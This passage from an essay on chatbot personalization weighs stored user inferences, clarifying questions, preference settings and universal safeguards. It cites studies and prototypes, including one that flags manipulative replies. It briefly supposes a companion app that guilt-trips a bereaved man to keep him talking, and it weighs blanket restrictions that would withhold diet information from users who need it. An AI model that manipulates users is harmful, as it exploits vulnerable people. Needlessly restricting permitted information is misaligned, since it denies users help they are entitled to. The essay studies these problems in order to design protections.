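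The third case is a man who writes about drinking a bottle of wine every night and doesn't want the chatbot to treat him as someone with an alcohol problem. The inference may be correct, and if so, he would have to lie to use a control that only lets him mark it "wrong". He also needs a "don't use this" option. The provider could then stop the label from affecting his recipes and holiday plans. If he later wrote that he had stopped drinking suddenly and his hands were shaking, the chatbot could still warn him that alcohol withdrawal can be dangerous, because the warning would depend on that message, not a stored label.

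If a user rejects a chatbot's inference that he is an alcoholic, the system might record his refusal as "don't treat as an alcoholic", which reveals what he wanted removed. A broader instruction, such as "make no inferences about my health", would reveal less, but it would also block inferences he might have welcomed.

### Asking, letting users choose, and protecting everyone

A chatbot can ask users about themselves instead of inferring the answer. This works best when it asks what they need rather than which group they belong to. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages phrased to hint at a wish for reassurance. People answered that the writer wanted reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when the messages were addressed to another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined sending them to an AI. A chatbot that always responded to such messages with comfort would therefore often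 be wrong. It could instead ask whether the user wants advice or just wants to talk.

Questions have drawbacks too. They slow the conversation down, and some reveal what the chatbot suspects, as when a user asks about tablets and gets a question about suicide. People also lie when the truth would put them at a disadvantage, as the 13-year-old does about her age.

User-set preferences let people state once how they want the chatbot to treat them. An autistic user could ask for exact wording without mentioning autism. But many people never look at such settings. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of British chatbot users, which found that they made little use of privacy controls and that many misunderstood what the controls do. Preferences also go out of date, and someone who is becoming manic is unlikely to switch on a cautious mode.

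Some prototypes reduce the effort by suggesting a preference that the user can correct. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people chose between two options, and the system then described what the choice implied about their values. They could adjust this description before submitting it. The AI research assistant in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) lets users edit or switch off its inferences about them, and it highlights the parts of a report that it personalized. The highlighting meets the third requirement better than ChatGPT's general list does. However, these systems deal with values and research interests, and a suggestion such as "you seem to be depressed" would need much more care.

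A safeguard given to everyone doesn't require guessing anything about the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents a prototype that checks the chatbot's replies for manipulation. When it finds some, it shows a notice with the type of pressure and a one-sentence explanation of how it works. The user can dismiss the notice or open the reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, along with a possible hidden incentive behind them. If a companion app tried to keep a bereaved man talking by making him feel guilty, the notice could appear whether or not anyone knew he was bereaved. The detector can still misjudge a reply, and users who see too many notices may stop reading them.

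The main objection to universal safeguards is that they restrict people who don't need them. OpenAI defends age prediction partly by saying it lets the company "treat adults like adults", and eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Age Detection System Includes 'Selfie' Verification* describes the idea as applying stricter rules to minors without limiting all users. The objection is stronger for some safeguards than for others. To help users like the 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, a chatbot could begin its diet advice by suggesting that the reader see a professional, which would take other readers a few seconds to read. Removing weights and portion sizes from everyone's diet advice would protect her better, but it would also deprive a man with diabetes of that information when his doctor has told him to lose weight.
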